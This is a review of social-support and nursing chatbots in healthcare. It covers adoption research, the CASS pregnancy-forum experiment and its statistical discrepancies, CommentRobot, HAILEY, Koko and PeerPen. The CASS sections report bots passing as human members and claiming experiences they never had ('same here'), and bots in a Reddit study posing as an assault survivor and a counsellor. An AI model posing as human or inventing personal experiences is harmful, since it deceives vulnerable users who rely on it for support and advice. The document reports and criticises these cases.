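# Social-support and nursing chatbots in healthcare: how patients and staff adopt them, and the risks

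## What health chatbots are and where patients and staff meet them

A health chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation, in text or speech, with a patient or with someone who works in healthcare. "Conversational agent" means the same thing. Some authors use "chatbot" only for programs that use artificial intelligence, but Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, favour a wider definition that covers any program designed to imitate human conversation. The wider definition suits the field's long history because it includes ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, which dates from 1966 and ran on a list of hand-written rules. Most chatbots since 2023 run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to continue a passage of text by training on very large amounts of it.

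Patients use chatbots for facts about an illness, for comfort, or for help after leaving hospital. Clinicians use them to look things up and write. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) sorted 286 studies by purpose and found 96 on patients or the public seeking health information, 77 on support for clinical decisions and only 18 on emotional support.

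### Online health communities and social support

Online health communities, which long predate LLMs, are forums or groups where people with a shared condition exchange advice and comfort. Patients, carers, charities or health professionals may run them. *A mixed studies systematic review on the health and wellbeing effects* (Mills, Drury and colleagues, 2025) cites a Long Covid group with 66,000 members and about 2,000 posts a month. Most replies come from peer supporters, who are members or volunteers rather than clinicians. The 100 studies in the review suggest that such groups help people feel less alone and adjust to their condition. The findings on physical health are inconclusive, and reading about other members' bad experiences can make some people more anxious.

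The format of an online community affects the support its members give each other. Li (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Peer Support in Forum-based and Chat-based Mental Health*, compared 182,778 messages from 20 forums and 20 chat groups on Chinese platforms. Forums, where each post opens a thread that stays in place for days or longer, had more advice and comfort. Chat groups, where messages scroll past in a single stream, had more companionship, meaning off-topic talk that people enjoy for its own sake.

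Researchers who classify these messages usually start from five types of social support that Carolyn Cutrona and Julie Suhr set out in 1992:

- informational support: facts, advice or suggestions for someone facing a problem
- emotional support: empathy, encouragement or reassurance for someone in distress
- esteem support: praise for a person's worth or abilities
- network support: contact with others in the same position
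- tangible support: practical help, such as money or a lift to the clinic

*Social Support Among Women With Potential Essure-Related Complaints*, a study of a Facebook group about a sterilisation implant, sorts informational support into several categories, including advice, referral to experts, teaching and personal experience.

Informational and emotional support are the main kinds of support people exchange online. In *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support*, Wang, Kraut and Levine (2015) had raters score posts from a breast cancer forum for each kind on a scale from 1 to 7. One member told another, "I am truly inspired by you. Big cyber hugs". This post scored 5.7 for emotional support and 1.0 for informational support. Another post explained that "Extranodal extension occurs when the tumor extends through the wall of the lymph node" and said the finding usually matters little. It scored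 1.2 for emotional support and 4.5 for informational support. Unlike the first post, the second makes medical claims that could be wrong, which is one reason developers of support chatbots have often started with emotional support.

In the same forum, posts that disclosed fear or bad news drew more emotional support, while direct questions drew more information and less emotional support. Members who saw more emotional support were about a third less likely to leave at any given time. Those who saw more informational support were slightly more likely to leave, perhaps because they already had their answer. About 11% of opening posts received no reply, and responding to these is the most obvious use for a forum chatbot.

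### How a chatbot produces a reply

A scripted chatbot follows rules written in advance. ELIZA, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychotherapist by comparing each message with a ranked list of templates. One template, given in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), matches any sentence with "you", some further words, and then "me". ELIZA put the words in between into a stock question, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" If nothing matched, it used an all-purpose line. Users still found it comforting, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Later health chatbots often used a decision tree, in which the user answers each question by choosing from a few options. This gives the designer control over every sentence a patient will read, but the conversation stalls whenever the patient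 says something the tree doesn't cover. Fadhil and Schiavo (2019) warned in *Designing for Health Chatbots* that users are likely to give up on a bot that keeps answering "Sorry I didn't quite get that!"

A retrieval-based chatbot searches a store of existing posts and replies. When a new message *q* comes in, the program scores every stored pair of post *p* and reply *r*, and returns the reply with the highest score. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation* (2014) defines the score as a weighted sum:

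score(*q*, (*p*, *r*)) = Σ ω<sub>i</sub> Φ<sub>i</sub>(*q*, (*p*, *r*))

Each Φ<sub>i</sub> measures one kind of match, such as the number of shared words, and each ω<sub>i</sub> sets how much that match counts. Stored replies read naturally if people wrote them, but those people were answering somebody else. The tone is hard to adjust, and a reply can match on nearly every word and still name the wrong person or place, or the wrong drug in a health forum.

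Early neural chatbots composed their own sentences. Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, trained a pair of linked networks on 4.4 million post-reply pairs from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. The first network, the encoder, turns the incoming post into lists of numbers. The second, the decoder, writes the reply one word at a time, estimating the probability of each possible next word given the post and the words so far. Five human raters judged 39% of the best version's replies suitable, 37% neutral and 24% unsuitable. For a retrieval system using the same pairs, the figures were 30%, 39% and 31%. The neural system handled only exchanges of one post and one reply. The pregnancy-forum chatbot in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), *CASS*, belongs to this generation.

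LLM chatbots also write word by word, but their networks have learned from more text and can take in more at once. Developers train them on a very wide range of text instead of one site's posts, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. At each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and the operator's instructions. Many systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages, say from a hospital's own guidelines, and adds them to the model's input before it writes.

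Scripted and retrieval chatbots both choose from a finite stock of replies. Suppose a woman writes that her chemotherapy starts on the day of her son's wedding. A script has a fitting answer only if its author thought of weddings, and a retrieval system only if an earlier member had a similar conflict. A neural network can assign probabilities to the next word after any message, so it can write a sentence that nobody prepared. Early neural chatbots did this clumsily and LLMs do it well, but both can be wrong. Their errors can be harder for a patient to notice than a script's failure, because a fluent error about a dose looks just like a correct answer.

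Current products often combine the generations for this reason. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) built an appointment-booking agent from an LLM, document retrieval and fixed safety rules. It completed 91.8% of its tasks and met the safety requirements in 96.0% of the cases written to test them. Among mental health apps, Wysa has added generative AI to its originally rule-based system, while the makers of Woebot, an early, mostly scripted chatbot, closed it in 2025, as *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports.

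### Three arrangements

The same model can reply to a patient by itself, draft a reply for a person to send, or answer a staff member's question. The choice greatly affects safety because it determines who can catch a mistake.

When a chatbot replies by itself, the patient is usually the first person to read or hear the answer. In a forum, the chatbot posts under a member's message. On the phone, it is a generative AI voice agent, which *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) defines as an LLM-powered system that understands and produces natural speech in real time. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* covers one such agent, which makes repeated calls to older adults with chronic illness. At the bedside, the chatbot may be a robot. *FollowUpBot* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that travels to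 patients after surgery, talks with them face to face and writes the follow-up report. In the patient portal, the website where patients see their results and write to their clinic, a chatbot would explain a test result on request.

Drafting is most common in the patient record, where a patient writes through the portal, an LLM proposes an answer, and a clinician edits, sends or discards it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. A writing tool can also suggest wording to a peer supporter in a forum, or show a draft on a call handler's screen during a phone call. At the bedside, a nurse might check an AI-written version of the discharge instructions before handing it over. This check is worthwhile. *Artificial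 Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an evaluation in which simplified discharge documents were easier to read but contained inaccuracies and omissions, some of them relevant to safety.

Some health chatbots answer only staff and never address the patient. A nurse on a ward asks about a protocol, or a doctor asks for a summary of a long record. A nurse on an advice line can check a guideline while the caller waits, and a forum moderator can ask whether a post needs urgent attention. This use is spreading quickly among doctors. In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, 52% of 1,004 British general practitioners reported using generative AI in their clinical practice, up 24 percentage points from a year earlier.

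When a chatbot drafts text or answers staff questions, a person can check, change or stop its reply before it takes effect. This human review protects patients only as far as the reviewer checks the reply. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a particular worry on a busy shift.

### AI nurse agents and virtual nurses

An AI nurse agent is a chatbot that takes on conversational tasks usually done by nurses, such as calls before surgery or after discharge. The term is easily confused with "virtual nurse", which means a human nurse who works with hospital patients by video from another location. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 880 American bedside nurses whose hospitals had virtual nurses. The virtual nurses' most common tasks were watching patients at risk (53%), admissions and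 discharges (45%) and patient education (37%).

Some of those tasks overlap with what vendors propose for AI agents, but a virtual nurse brings a nurse's training and clinical judgement to the call, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other. Even with that training, the results were mixed. Of the bedside nurses, 57% said that virtual nurses did not reduce their workload, including 10% who said it went up. Several complained that somebody still had to walk to the bed. An AI agent can't do that either, and its answers may be wrong.

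### Acceptance and adoption

Researchers usually measure acceptance, a stated willingness to use a tool, by questionnaire. They need logs or observation to establish adoption, which is actual and continued use. In much of the literature on health chatbots, researchers measure acceptance and draw conclusions about adoption.

The usual theory behind the questionnaires is the technology acceptance model (TAM), which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. It explains people's willingness to use a tool by two beliefs, that the tool will help with the task (perceived usefulness) and that it will take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). In a typical study, people rate statements such as "this chatbot would help me manage my illness", and the researchers estimate how well the ratings predict an intention to use the chatbot. The unified theory of acceptance and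 use of technology (UTAUT), from 2003, adds two factors. Social influence is a person's sense that people who matter to them, such as a ward manager or family, want them to use the tool. Facilitating conditions are the training, equipment and support that make use possible. In UTAUT, these conditions affect use directly, while the other factors affect it through intention. For example, a nurse may intend to consult a chatbot but never do so because the ward's computers block it.

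In *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care*, Leoste, Rakić and colleagues (2026) observed 675 visitor passages past a robot in an Estonian hospital lobby. The robot could give directions and simple information. Visitors used its screen or app in 0.8% of passages when it stood alone, 2.5% when a poster explained its purpose, and 5.4% when an intern invited people to try the same robot. The three conditions ran on different days without random assignment, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit what UTAUT would predict. Staff interviewed saw value in the robot for children and families, but their interviews gave no indication that use would be so low, even with an invitation.

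With clinicians too, a questionnaire alone can make a tool look more successful than it is. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* summarises an early pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians' scores for perceived workload fell from 61 to 47, but they used only 20% of the drafts over five weeks and answered no faster.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Direct evidence of everyday use is scarce. Of the 286 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 64% evaluated the chatbot's output, usually in response to prompts written by researchers, and 44% relied on people's reports of their views or use. In 16%, participants talked to a chatbot as the researchers directed. Only seven studies (2.4%) documented use that researchers had not arranged. Some studies fell into more than one category. The review's search ended in July 2025, so the models studied are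 well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Field experiment | Does adding a chatbot to a real community change what members do? | Whether another community would react the same way |
| Laboratory experiment | How do people rate a message, and does the rating change if they learn that an AI wrote it? | How they would react when ill or distressed |
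| Audit of AI text | Are the replies accurate, safe and suited to the forum? | What readers make of them |
| Survey | Who says they would use a chatbot, and what beliefs go with that? | Whether they go on to use it |
| Controlled trial | Does the chatbot improve health or work compared with an alternative? | Whether the effect lasts in ordinary care |
| Deployment record | How often do people use it in routine care, and for what? | What would have happened without it |
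| Interview or focus group | How do patients and staff think it changes care? | How common their experience is |
| Incident report | What harm can happen, and by what route? | How often it happens |

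## A field experiment with a support chatbot in a pregnancy forum

In August 2019 a chatbot called CASS began replying to neglected posts on YouBaoBao, a Chinese forum for pregnant women and new mothers. Wang and colleagues, who built it, randomly chose which of these posts it would answer, then compared what happened to those posts and the rest, publishing the results in 2021. CASS predates LLM chatbots, but the experiment still matters because it measured the behaviour of a whole community, while most studies of support chatbots look only at the person who receives the message.

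It was unclear beforehand how other members would react to the bot's replies. A reply might draw attention to a post that people had scrolled past, or it might discourage them from responding because a post with an answer seems to need less help. In that case, a forum could end up with more replies but less human support.

### Posts that nobody answers

About 18% of posts on YouBaoBao got no reply, and the median wait for a first reply was 10 minutes. Getting no reply is probably worse than waiting for one, because someone who asks strangers for comfort and hears nothing may conclude that nobody cares or that their worry was silly.

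Forums differ in how quickly posts get replies and how many get none. In *Mind the Gap*, Fan, Liu and Pan measured reply times for 91,178 posts about depression on Reddit between 2018 and 2025. The median wait was 47 minutes, a quarter of posts went more than three hours without a reply, and 6.5% had no reply after three days. Replies were slower than on YouBaoBao, but a smaller share of posts went unanswered.

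Fan and colleagues also studied which kinds of first reply succeeded, counting a reply as a success if the poster said thank you or wrote more positively within 24 hours. Among otherwise similar posts, a first reply that gave emotional support had 49% higher odds of success. They matched posts by computer and did not assign replies at random, so differences between posts that the matching missed may explain some of this result. Still, it gives some support to Wang and colleagues' choice to concentrate on members who wanted emotional support.

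### How CASS worked

CASS handled each post in five steps.

1. **Collect.** The program gathered new posts from the forum and picked out those that members had overlooked.
2. **Classify.** A text classifier sorted the posts by the kind of support they asked for. Its accuracy was 0.86.
3. **Randomise.** The program assigned each eligible post to receive a reply from the bot or to be left alone.
4. **Generate.** For posts in the first group, a neural network wrote a reply. It had learned from 81,000 pairs of posts and replies.
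5. **Review.** A human operator had 10 seconds to check the reply before it appeared.

The fourth step let CASS attempt a reply to any post, unlike the scripted chatbots still usual in healthcare in 2019. The 81,000 pairs were a small training set even for the time, under 2% of what Shang and colleagues had used four years earlier. Wang and colleagues argued that the design would transfer easily to other communities, and needing little training data would help.

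The classifier was partly a safety measure, since bad medical advice can do more harm than clumsy comfort. But its accuracy of 0.86 means it put about one post in seven in the wrong category. The most serious errors would be medical questions classified as requests for comfort, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those there were. For example, a woman who writes that she is scared because she has started bleeding is asking for comfort, but she also needs to phone a hospital.

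Human review was meant to catch such cases. Ten seconds is enough to notice a rude or nonsensical reply, but it is little time to read a long post, judge whether anything in it is urgent, and decide that a friendly sentence would be the wrong response. Operators also watched only from 8 a.m. to midnight. New mothers are often awake outside those hours, when fewer members are around to answer. A permanent service run this way would have to pay for a night shift, post unchecked replies overnight, or stop replying overnight, when it would be most useful.

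### What happened to the posts

The trial covered 3,445 overlooked posts. CASS replied to 1,728 of them and did not reply to the other 1,717. The main outcome was whether a human member ever replied.

| | CASS replied | CASS did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the group | 1,728 | 1,717 |
| No human reply | 433 (25.1%) | 595 (34.7%) |
| At least one human reply | 1,295 (74.9%) | 1,122 (65.3%) |

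In the comparison group, 34.7% of posts got no human reply, well above the forum's usual 18%, because posts that got a quick answer never entered the trial. A reply from the bot cut the share of posts without a human reply by 9.6 percentage points, so roughly one extra post got an answer from a person for every ten the bot replied to. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6.6 to 12.6 points, or 8 to 15 bot replies per extra post. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance with so many posts.

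Taken at face value, this result counters the worry about crowding out, because members were more likely to join in alongside the bot.

Why they did so is less clear. Perhaps the bot's sentence made the thread feel friendlier or gave people something to respond to. But many forums move a thread back to the top of the page whenever someone replies, and most show the number of replies next to the title. If YouBaoBao's pages worked like this, a meaningless reply might have had much the same effect. The trial had no group of posts that received a meaningless reply, or one from a human volunteer, so it can't separate the effect of the bot's words from the effect of getting any reply. If the added visibility explains the result, replacing CASS with a model from 2026 would change little, and a forum could get the same benefit by moving unanswered posts up the page.

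The 9.6 points may also overstate the gain to the forum as a whole, because all 3,445 posts competed for the attention of the same members. Suppose a member has time to answer only five posts in an evening, and the bot's activity leads her to choose one of its threads over a post in the comparison group. The bot's group gains a reply and the comparison group loses one, so the gap between them widens by two replies while the forum gains none. Some of the measured effect could be a transfer of this kind. To rule it out, researchers would need to switch the bot on and off for the whole forum on randomly chosen days, or randomise entire communities.

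Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much human members took part once they had joined a thread. The bot seems to have helped threads get started without making them more active.

The researchers also examined the emotional tone of posters' replies when they returned to their threads. Tone improved for 48% of those in the CASS group and 38% in the comparison group. This result is the weakest part of the evidence, although it is the closest the experiment came to measuring whether anyone felt better.

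### Errors and gaps in the statistics

The comparison of tone includes only posters who came back and wrote something, and the bot could easily have influenced who did. Everybody in the CASS group had at least one reply, while 595 posters in the comparison group had none and therefore had little reason to return. If the bot prompted the more cheerful posters to come back and say thanks, the share of returning posters with an improved tone would go up even if nobody felt any better. Randomisation made the two groups of posts alike at the start, but it can't ensure that the posters who returned were alike too.

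One partial remedy is to keep the silent posters in the calculation. Fan and colleagues did this in their Reddit analysis by counting a reply as unsuccessful if the poster never came back. The measure is crude, since some people who feel better just close the app, but the bot can't raise its score merely by changing who is in the sample.

The reported significance of the difference in tone also doesn't match the test statistic. Wang and colleagues report *p* < 0.05 with a *t* statistic of −1.433, but in a sample of this size, *t* has to be beyond about ±1.96 to reach that threshold. A value of −1.433 corresponds to *p* of about 0.15, so a difference at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if the bot had no effect.

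That number is odd, because a gap between 48% and 38% across around 1,300 ratings should produce a test statistic of about 3.6, which is comfortably significant. Either the *t* value belongs to some other measure, such as the average change in tone, or one of the figures is a misprint. The sample sizes don't agree either, since the counts of 759 and 536 add up to 1,295 but the paper reports 1,319 ratings. The final published text explains neither discrepancy. Given these problems and the selection problem, the tone result is best treated as tentative.

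A third discrepancy is more serious because it concerns the main finding. The analysis of participation uses 997 threads from the CASS group. If these are the threads in which a human replied, almost 300 are missing, since there should be 1,295 (1,728 minus the 433 that got no human reply).

If 997 were the correct count, 731 of the bot's 1,728 posts (42.3%) would have had no human reply, compared with 34.7% in the comparison group. The bot would then have discouraged people from replying, which is the opposite of the reported headline result.

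There may well be an innocent explanation. The researchers may have dropped some threads from this analysis because they lacked data on the members involved, or applied a filter they forgot to describe. The figures of 433 and 595 are consistent with the group sizes and the stated conclusion, so the main result is more likely right than wrong. But the published version also gives 997 without explaining it, and readers can't settle the matter without the underlying data. Anyone who cites CASS as proof that chatbots encourage human support should mention the unexplained figure.

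Even with the right count, the flat result on participation would be hard to interpret. If the main finding holds, about 166 of the CASS group's threads had a human reply only because the bot had posted there. Those threads were presumably among the least interesting in the forum and likely to stop after one short reply. Including them would lower the average and could hide a real increase elsewhere. Comparing all 1,728 posts in one group with all 1,717 in the other, and counting unanswered posts as zero, would avoid this problem.

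### The bot's concealed identity

Members of YouBaoBao did not know that CASS was a machine. It posted as if it were another member, and the researchers disclosed what it was only after the experiment.

Besides not being labeled as a chatbot, CASS could claim experiences it had never had. In one of the paper's examples, which comes from offline testing and not from the live forum, a mother complains of being tired and CASS answers "same here". From another mother, that reply would be real support, because it would tell her that someone else is going through the same thing. But CASS had no baby and did not get tired. The network had learned from replies by people, many of whom did have babies and were likely to say "same here", and not from a rule telling it to lie. Any model that learns to imitate peer supporters will tend to claim their experiences too, unless its developers train or instruct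 it not to.

Wang and colleagues disguised CASS because they wanted members to react to the replies themselves. People may respond differently to the same words once they know a machine wrote them, so labeling CASS as a bot would have mixed the effect of the support with the effect of members' opinions about bots. The next section covers experiments on this label effect.

The argument has some merit, but it doesn't show that the researchers had to conceal the bot. They could have labelled half of its posts and compared the responses to each half, though the unlabelled posts would still have deceived members. They could also have asked members in advance whether they would accept an experiment in which some replies came from software, without saying which. Instead, women who were pregnant or had just given birth took part in a study they had no chance to refuse. The concealment also makes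 the results less useful, because a forum that plans to tell its members about a bot can't assume that they will respond as YouBaoBao's did.

A later experiment on Reddit shows how badly a community can take this. To test whether AI could change people's minds, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand LLM-written comments in r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of the identities the bots assumed, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Falsely claiming to be a counsellor is worse than saying "same here", because a reader might take the comment as professional advice and act on it.

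The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it unauthorised. The university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer described the work as "improper and highly unethical", and the university told reporters that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. CASS had human operators and a kinder purpose, but it also used software that posed as people to members who had not agreed to it, which would be much harder to do without repercussions now.

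### Experiments with LLMs since CASS

No field experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have repeated the CASS design with an LLM, randomly assigning its replies to posts in a health forum and measuring how other members respond. The peer-support service Koko has run a trial of AI-written support, described in the next section, but its users don't post in public threads that others can join.

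In the most similar later study, *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) examined CommentRobot, an LLM chatbot that Weibo runs from an openly labelled account. Users call the bot by typing its name in a post, but it can't keep up with demand and answers only about 40% of these requests. This let the researchers compare posts it answered with posts it didn't. They collected over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024. Posts with a comment from the bot later received 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Much of the extra discussion was between people rather than with the bot.

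This agrees with the CASS result and comes from a far larger sample, but nobody assigned the bot's comments at random. CommentRobot was more likely to reply to less active users, and it was about 27 percentage points less likely to answer people who shared their feelings than people who asked it for a comment. It did not reply to one user who wrote "I feel a bit depressed". Gao and colleagues adjusted for many such differences. They also compared posts using moments when the bot was busy, reasoning that a rush of other requests makes it skip a post for reasons unrelated to the post itself. The result pointed in the same direction, but one version of the estimate implies that a single bot comment multiplies the number of human comments by about seventeen. That isn't believable and suggests that the method was also picking up something else, so the study is better evidence for the direction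 of the effect than for its size.

For a support forum, the most relevant posts are those in which users shared feelings or daily troubles. When the bot did answer these, comments increased by about 29%, compared with about 23% for plain requests. Its replies were brief. To a user who was nervous about an exam, it wrote, "Keep it up! I will pray for you." The reader knew from the account's label that an LLM had written this, but a label doesn't prevent an LLM from claiming to do things that only a person does.

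Gao and colleagues backed up the Weibo data with a randomised online experiment on 348 active users. Participants saw a post with no comment, a comment from a person, or a comment from the bot, and rated how likely they were to like the post or comment on it. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that human and bot comments raised these ratings equally compared with no comment. The ratings are stated intentions about sample posts, so they show acceptance rather than behaviour. Even so, they weaken the case for disguising a bot, as was done with CASS. If people will join a thread after a comment from a bot they recognise as one, a forum may not need to deceive anyone to get the benefit.

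The experiment also included a group that saw a comment from a person, a comparison that CASS lacked. Participants who said they would engage mostly explained that the bot's comment was relevant to the post, and for emotional posts many mentioned its warmth. These answers are evidence against the idea that any reply would be enough, but they don't rule it out. People can't always explain why they clicked on something, and a questionnaire can't capture the effect of a reply moving a post up the page.

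Like CASS, CommentRobot had little effect on wider participation. People who received its comments did not post more overall, but they wrote more posts about the bot or addressed to it. In a health forum this would be only partly good, since a member who starts writing to the bot may write less to other members.

Weibo's users had mostly asked for the bot's attention, unlike the women on YouBaoBao. But CommentRobot also comments uninvited on random posts. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, a 2025 study of these exchanges, describes both fascination and frustration, and mentions a group called the "Robert Victims Alliance", after the bot's nickname, in which over 390,000 members share screenshots of its replies. Much of this is in fun, but an off-key remark that is amusing under a photo of someone's lunch would be cruel under a post about a miscarriage.

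These counts of comments and likes do not measure the quality of the human replies. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment in which people held discussions on a purpose-built platform with AI tools that suggested replies, gave feedback on drafts or started conversations. The tools increased participation and the amount of content, but the human conversation tended to be of lower quality after AI had entered a thread. The CASS trial would have missed such a decline, because it counted both a thoughtful paragraph and a one-word reply as an answer.

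A forum could also reduce unanswered posts without using a chatbot to write replies. Fan and colleagues propose a system called RiskMatch, which predicts which posts are likely to wait longest and shows them to members with a record of giving emotional support. They estimate from past data that it would cut the median wait by 26 minutes for the fifth of posts at highest risk of a long wait. People would write the replies, so a "same here" could be true. But nobody has tried RiskMatch on a live forum, and the estimate assumes that the chosen helpers would respond as they had in the past. The published formula scores helpers only by how often they have given emotional support before. Without a limit on requests, RiskMatch would keep sending the highest-risk posts to the same few members, who might eventually stop answering.

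## Experiments on AI-written support and on telling people it is AI

CASS wrote whole replies and passed as a member of the forum. AI can also help a peer supporter write, so that the person in distress still hears from a human. In that case, it matters how much of the reply the human wrote and whether the reader knows that AI helped.

### Feedback on a peer supporter's draft

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, built a writing aid called HAILEY for TalkLife, a large platform where people discuss their mental health with each other. Most supporters there have no training, and highly empathic replies are rare.

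When a supporter clicks a prompt above the text box, HAILEY reads the original post and the supporter's draft reply, then suggests sentences to add and replacements for existing ones. In the paper's example, someone writes that their job is getting more stressful every day, and the supporter has typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The supporter can accept an edit with a click, reword it, ask for other suggestions or ignore them all.

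The suggestions come from a small language model adapted from GPT-2, released in 2019. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. The model tried out edits and received a higher reward when the text scored higher on empathy, fluency and fit to the post.

In the 2021 trial, 300 TalkLife users each replied to ten old posts, with 139 users assigned to HAILEY and 161 working without it. Both groups first had a short lesson on empathy. A separate program scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 6. The average was 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, which is the 19.6% increase usually quoted.

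That percentage makes the gain sound bigger than it was, because both averages are near the bottom of the scale and only 0.29 points apart. The model had also been trained to raise scores on this scale, so a rise was likely whether or not readers would notice any difference. In a better test, 50 other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies to the same post. They rated the HAILEY-assisted reply more empathic in 46.9% of pairs, the unaided reply more empathic in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. Excluding ties, they rated the HAILEY-assisted reply more empathic in about 56% of pairs.

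The gain was larger among the 91 participants who said afterwards that they had found the writing hard. Their replies averaged 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, while the other participants' replies averaged 1.79 and 1.60. People who don't know what to say would plausibly benefit most, but using HAILEY could have changed who found the task hard, so the people who struggled in the two conditions may not be comparable.

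The short lesson, a cheaper intervention than HAILEY, may have helped participants as much. Even without HAILEY, their replies scored well above those the same posts had originally received on TalkLife (1.48 against 1.11). Some of this gap probably reflects the kind of person who volunteers for a study, but some may be due to the lesson.

HAILEY's users did not rely on it heavily. Among those whose pattern of use the researchers could classify, 22% never asked for a suggestion and under 3% used one for every post. One participant complained that the feedback would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". CASS's "same here" had the same fault, but HAILEY's users could delete such a sentence before anyone else read it.

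For safety, the trial took place outside TalkLife, and the people who had written the posts never received the replies. It showed that feedback can change what supporters write and that other users slightly prefer the resulting replies, but it did not test whether the replies comfort the people they are meant for.

### Koko's live trial

Koko is a peer-support service where users write about a problem and other users answer. For a few days in October 2022, it offered those answering a draft by GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, which they could edit, send or reject. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes co-founder Rob Morris's announcement on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support through some 30,000 messages involving AI. He said recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, and response times fell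 by half, to under a minute.

Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had not told its users about the AI. Luke Stark, who studies information and media, objected to deceiving potentially vulnerable people in a study that no ethics board seemed to have reviewed. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the members who chose to use the AI.

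Morris replied that the tweet had been unclear. Users had heard about the bot when they joined, and each message carried the notice "written in collaboration with kokobot". According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that the messages had put off the Koko team, not the users. He also argued that a university could have run the same study without formal consent, because it added no risk and Koko collected no identifying information.

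If the notice appeared as Morris described, it is a fair defence against the charge of secrecy but a weaker one on consent. People learned from it that AI had been involved only after the message had reached them, and it contained no request for their agreement to take part in a test. On its page on Discord, the chat platform it used, Koko also promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A user who had read that could easily miss a short notice or not take it in.

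How to interpret the ratings also depends on whether users read the notice. If they did, they preferred the AI-assisted messages even though they knew about the AI, which is nearly the opposite of what the tweet seemed to suggest. If they overlooked it, the ratings are not evidence about the effect of disclosure. Helpers also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used AI for easier posts. Koko is an important case in the argument over consent, but it had no plans to publish the study, and the results are too poorly documented to support either side on how people react to AI-written comfort.

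### PeerPen and the supporter's sense of authorship

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) described a newer writing aid built into a copy of Reddit's interface. One button generates a complete draft, and another suggests edits to what the supporter has written. The researchers watched 15 people use it on four or five real posts each and then interviewed them.

Eight of the 15 participants mostly read support forums without replying, and they said in interviews that this was because they were uncomfortable writing supportive messages. Several participants said PeerPen would make them more willing to reply. One, who feared saying the wrong thing to someone in crisis, valued having a "launch pad". Others said PeerPen added work because its suggestions were slow to arrive, repetitive or full of stock phrases that needed rewriting.

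Participants' sense that a reply was their own depended largely on whether they or the AI wrote first. Those who wrote a reply and then asked for edits tended to describe working with the AI, while two who started from a generated draft felt they were cleaning up after it. This favours HAILEY's approach over Koko's, at least for supporters.

Five participants were uncomfortable with using AI at all to answer people in serious distress. One worried that because the tool made replying easier, supporters would no longer stop to imagine how the other person feels. A forum moderator thought that someone with suicidal thoughts might feel worse if they found out that the person replying had not bothered to write the comment themselves.

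Participants also expected that once everyone knew such a tool was available, readers might doubt even a message that someone had spent half an hour writing without AI. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover".

These 15 people were predicting how readers would feel, after using the tool for an hour. Several forums had refused to let the researchers recruit, so the sample probably lacks the strongest opponents of AI support. Experiments on labelling are better evidence of how readers respond when they learn or suspect that AI wrote a message.

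### The label effect

The label effect is the change in how people rate the same message when told that an AI wrote it. Researchers usually report its size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings under the two labels divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

*d* = (*M*<sub>human label</sub> − *M*<sub>AI label</sub>) / *SD*

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

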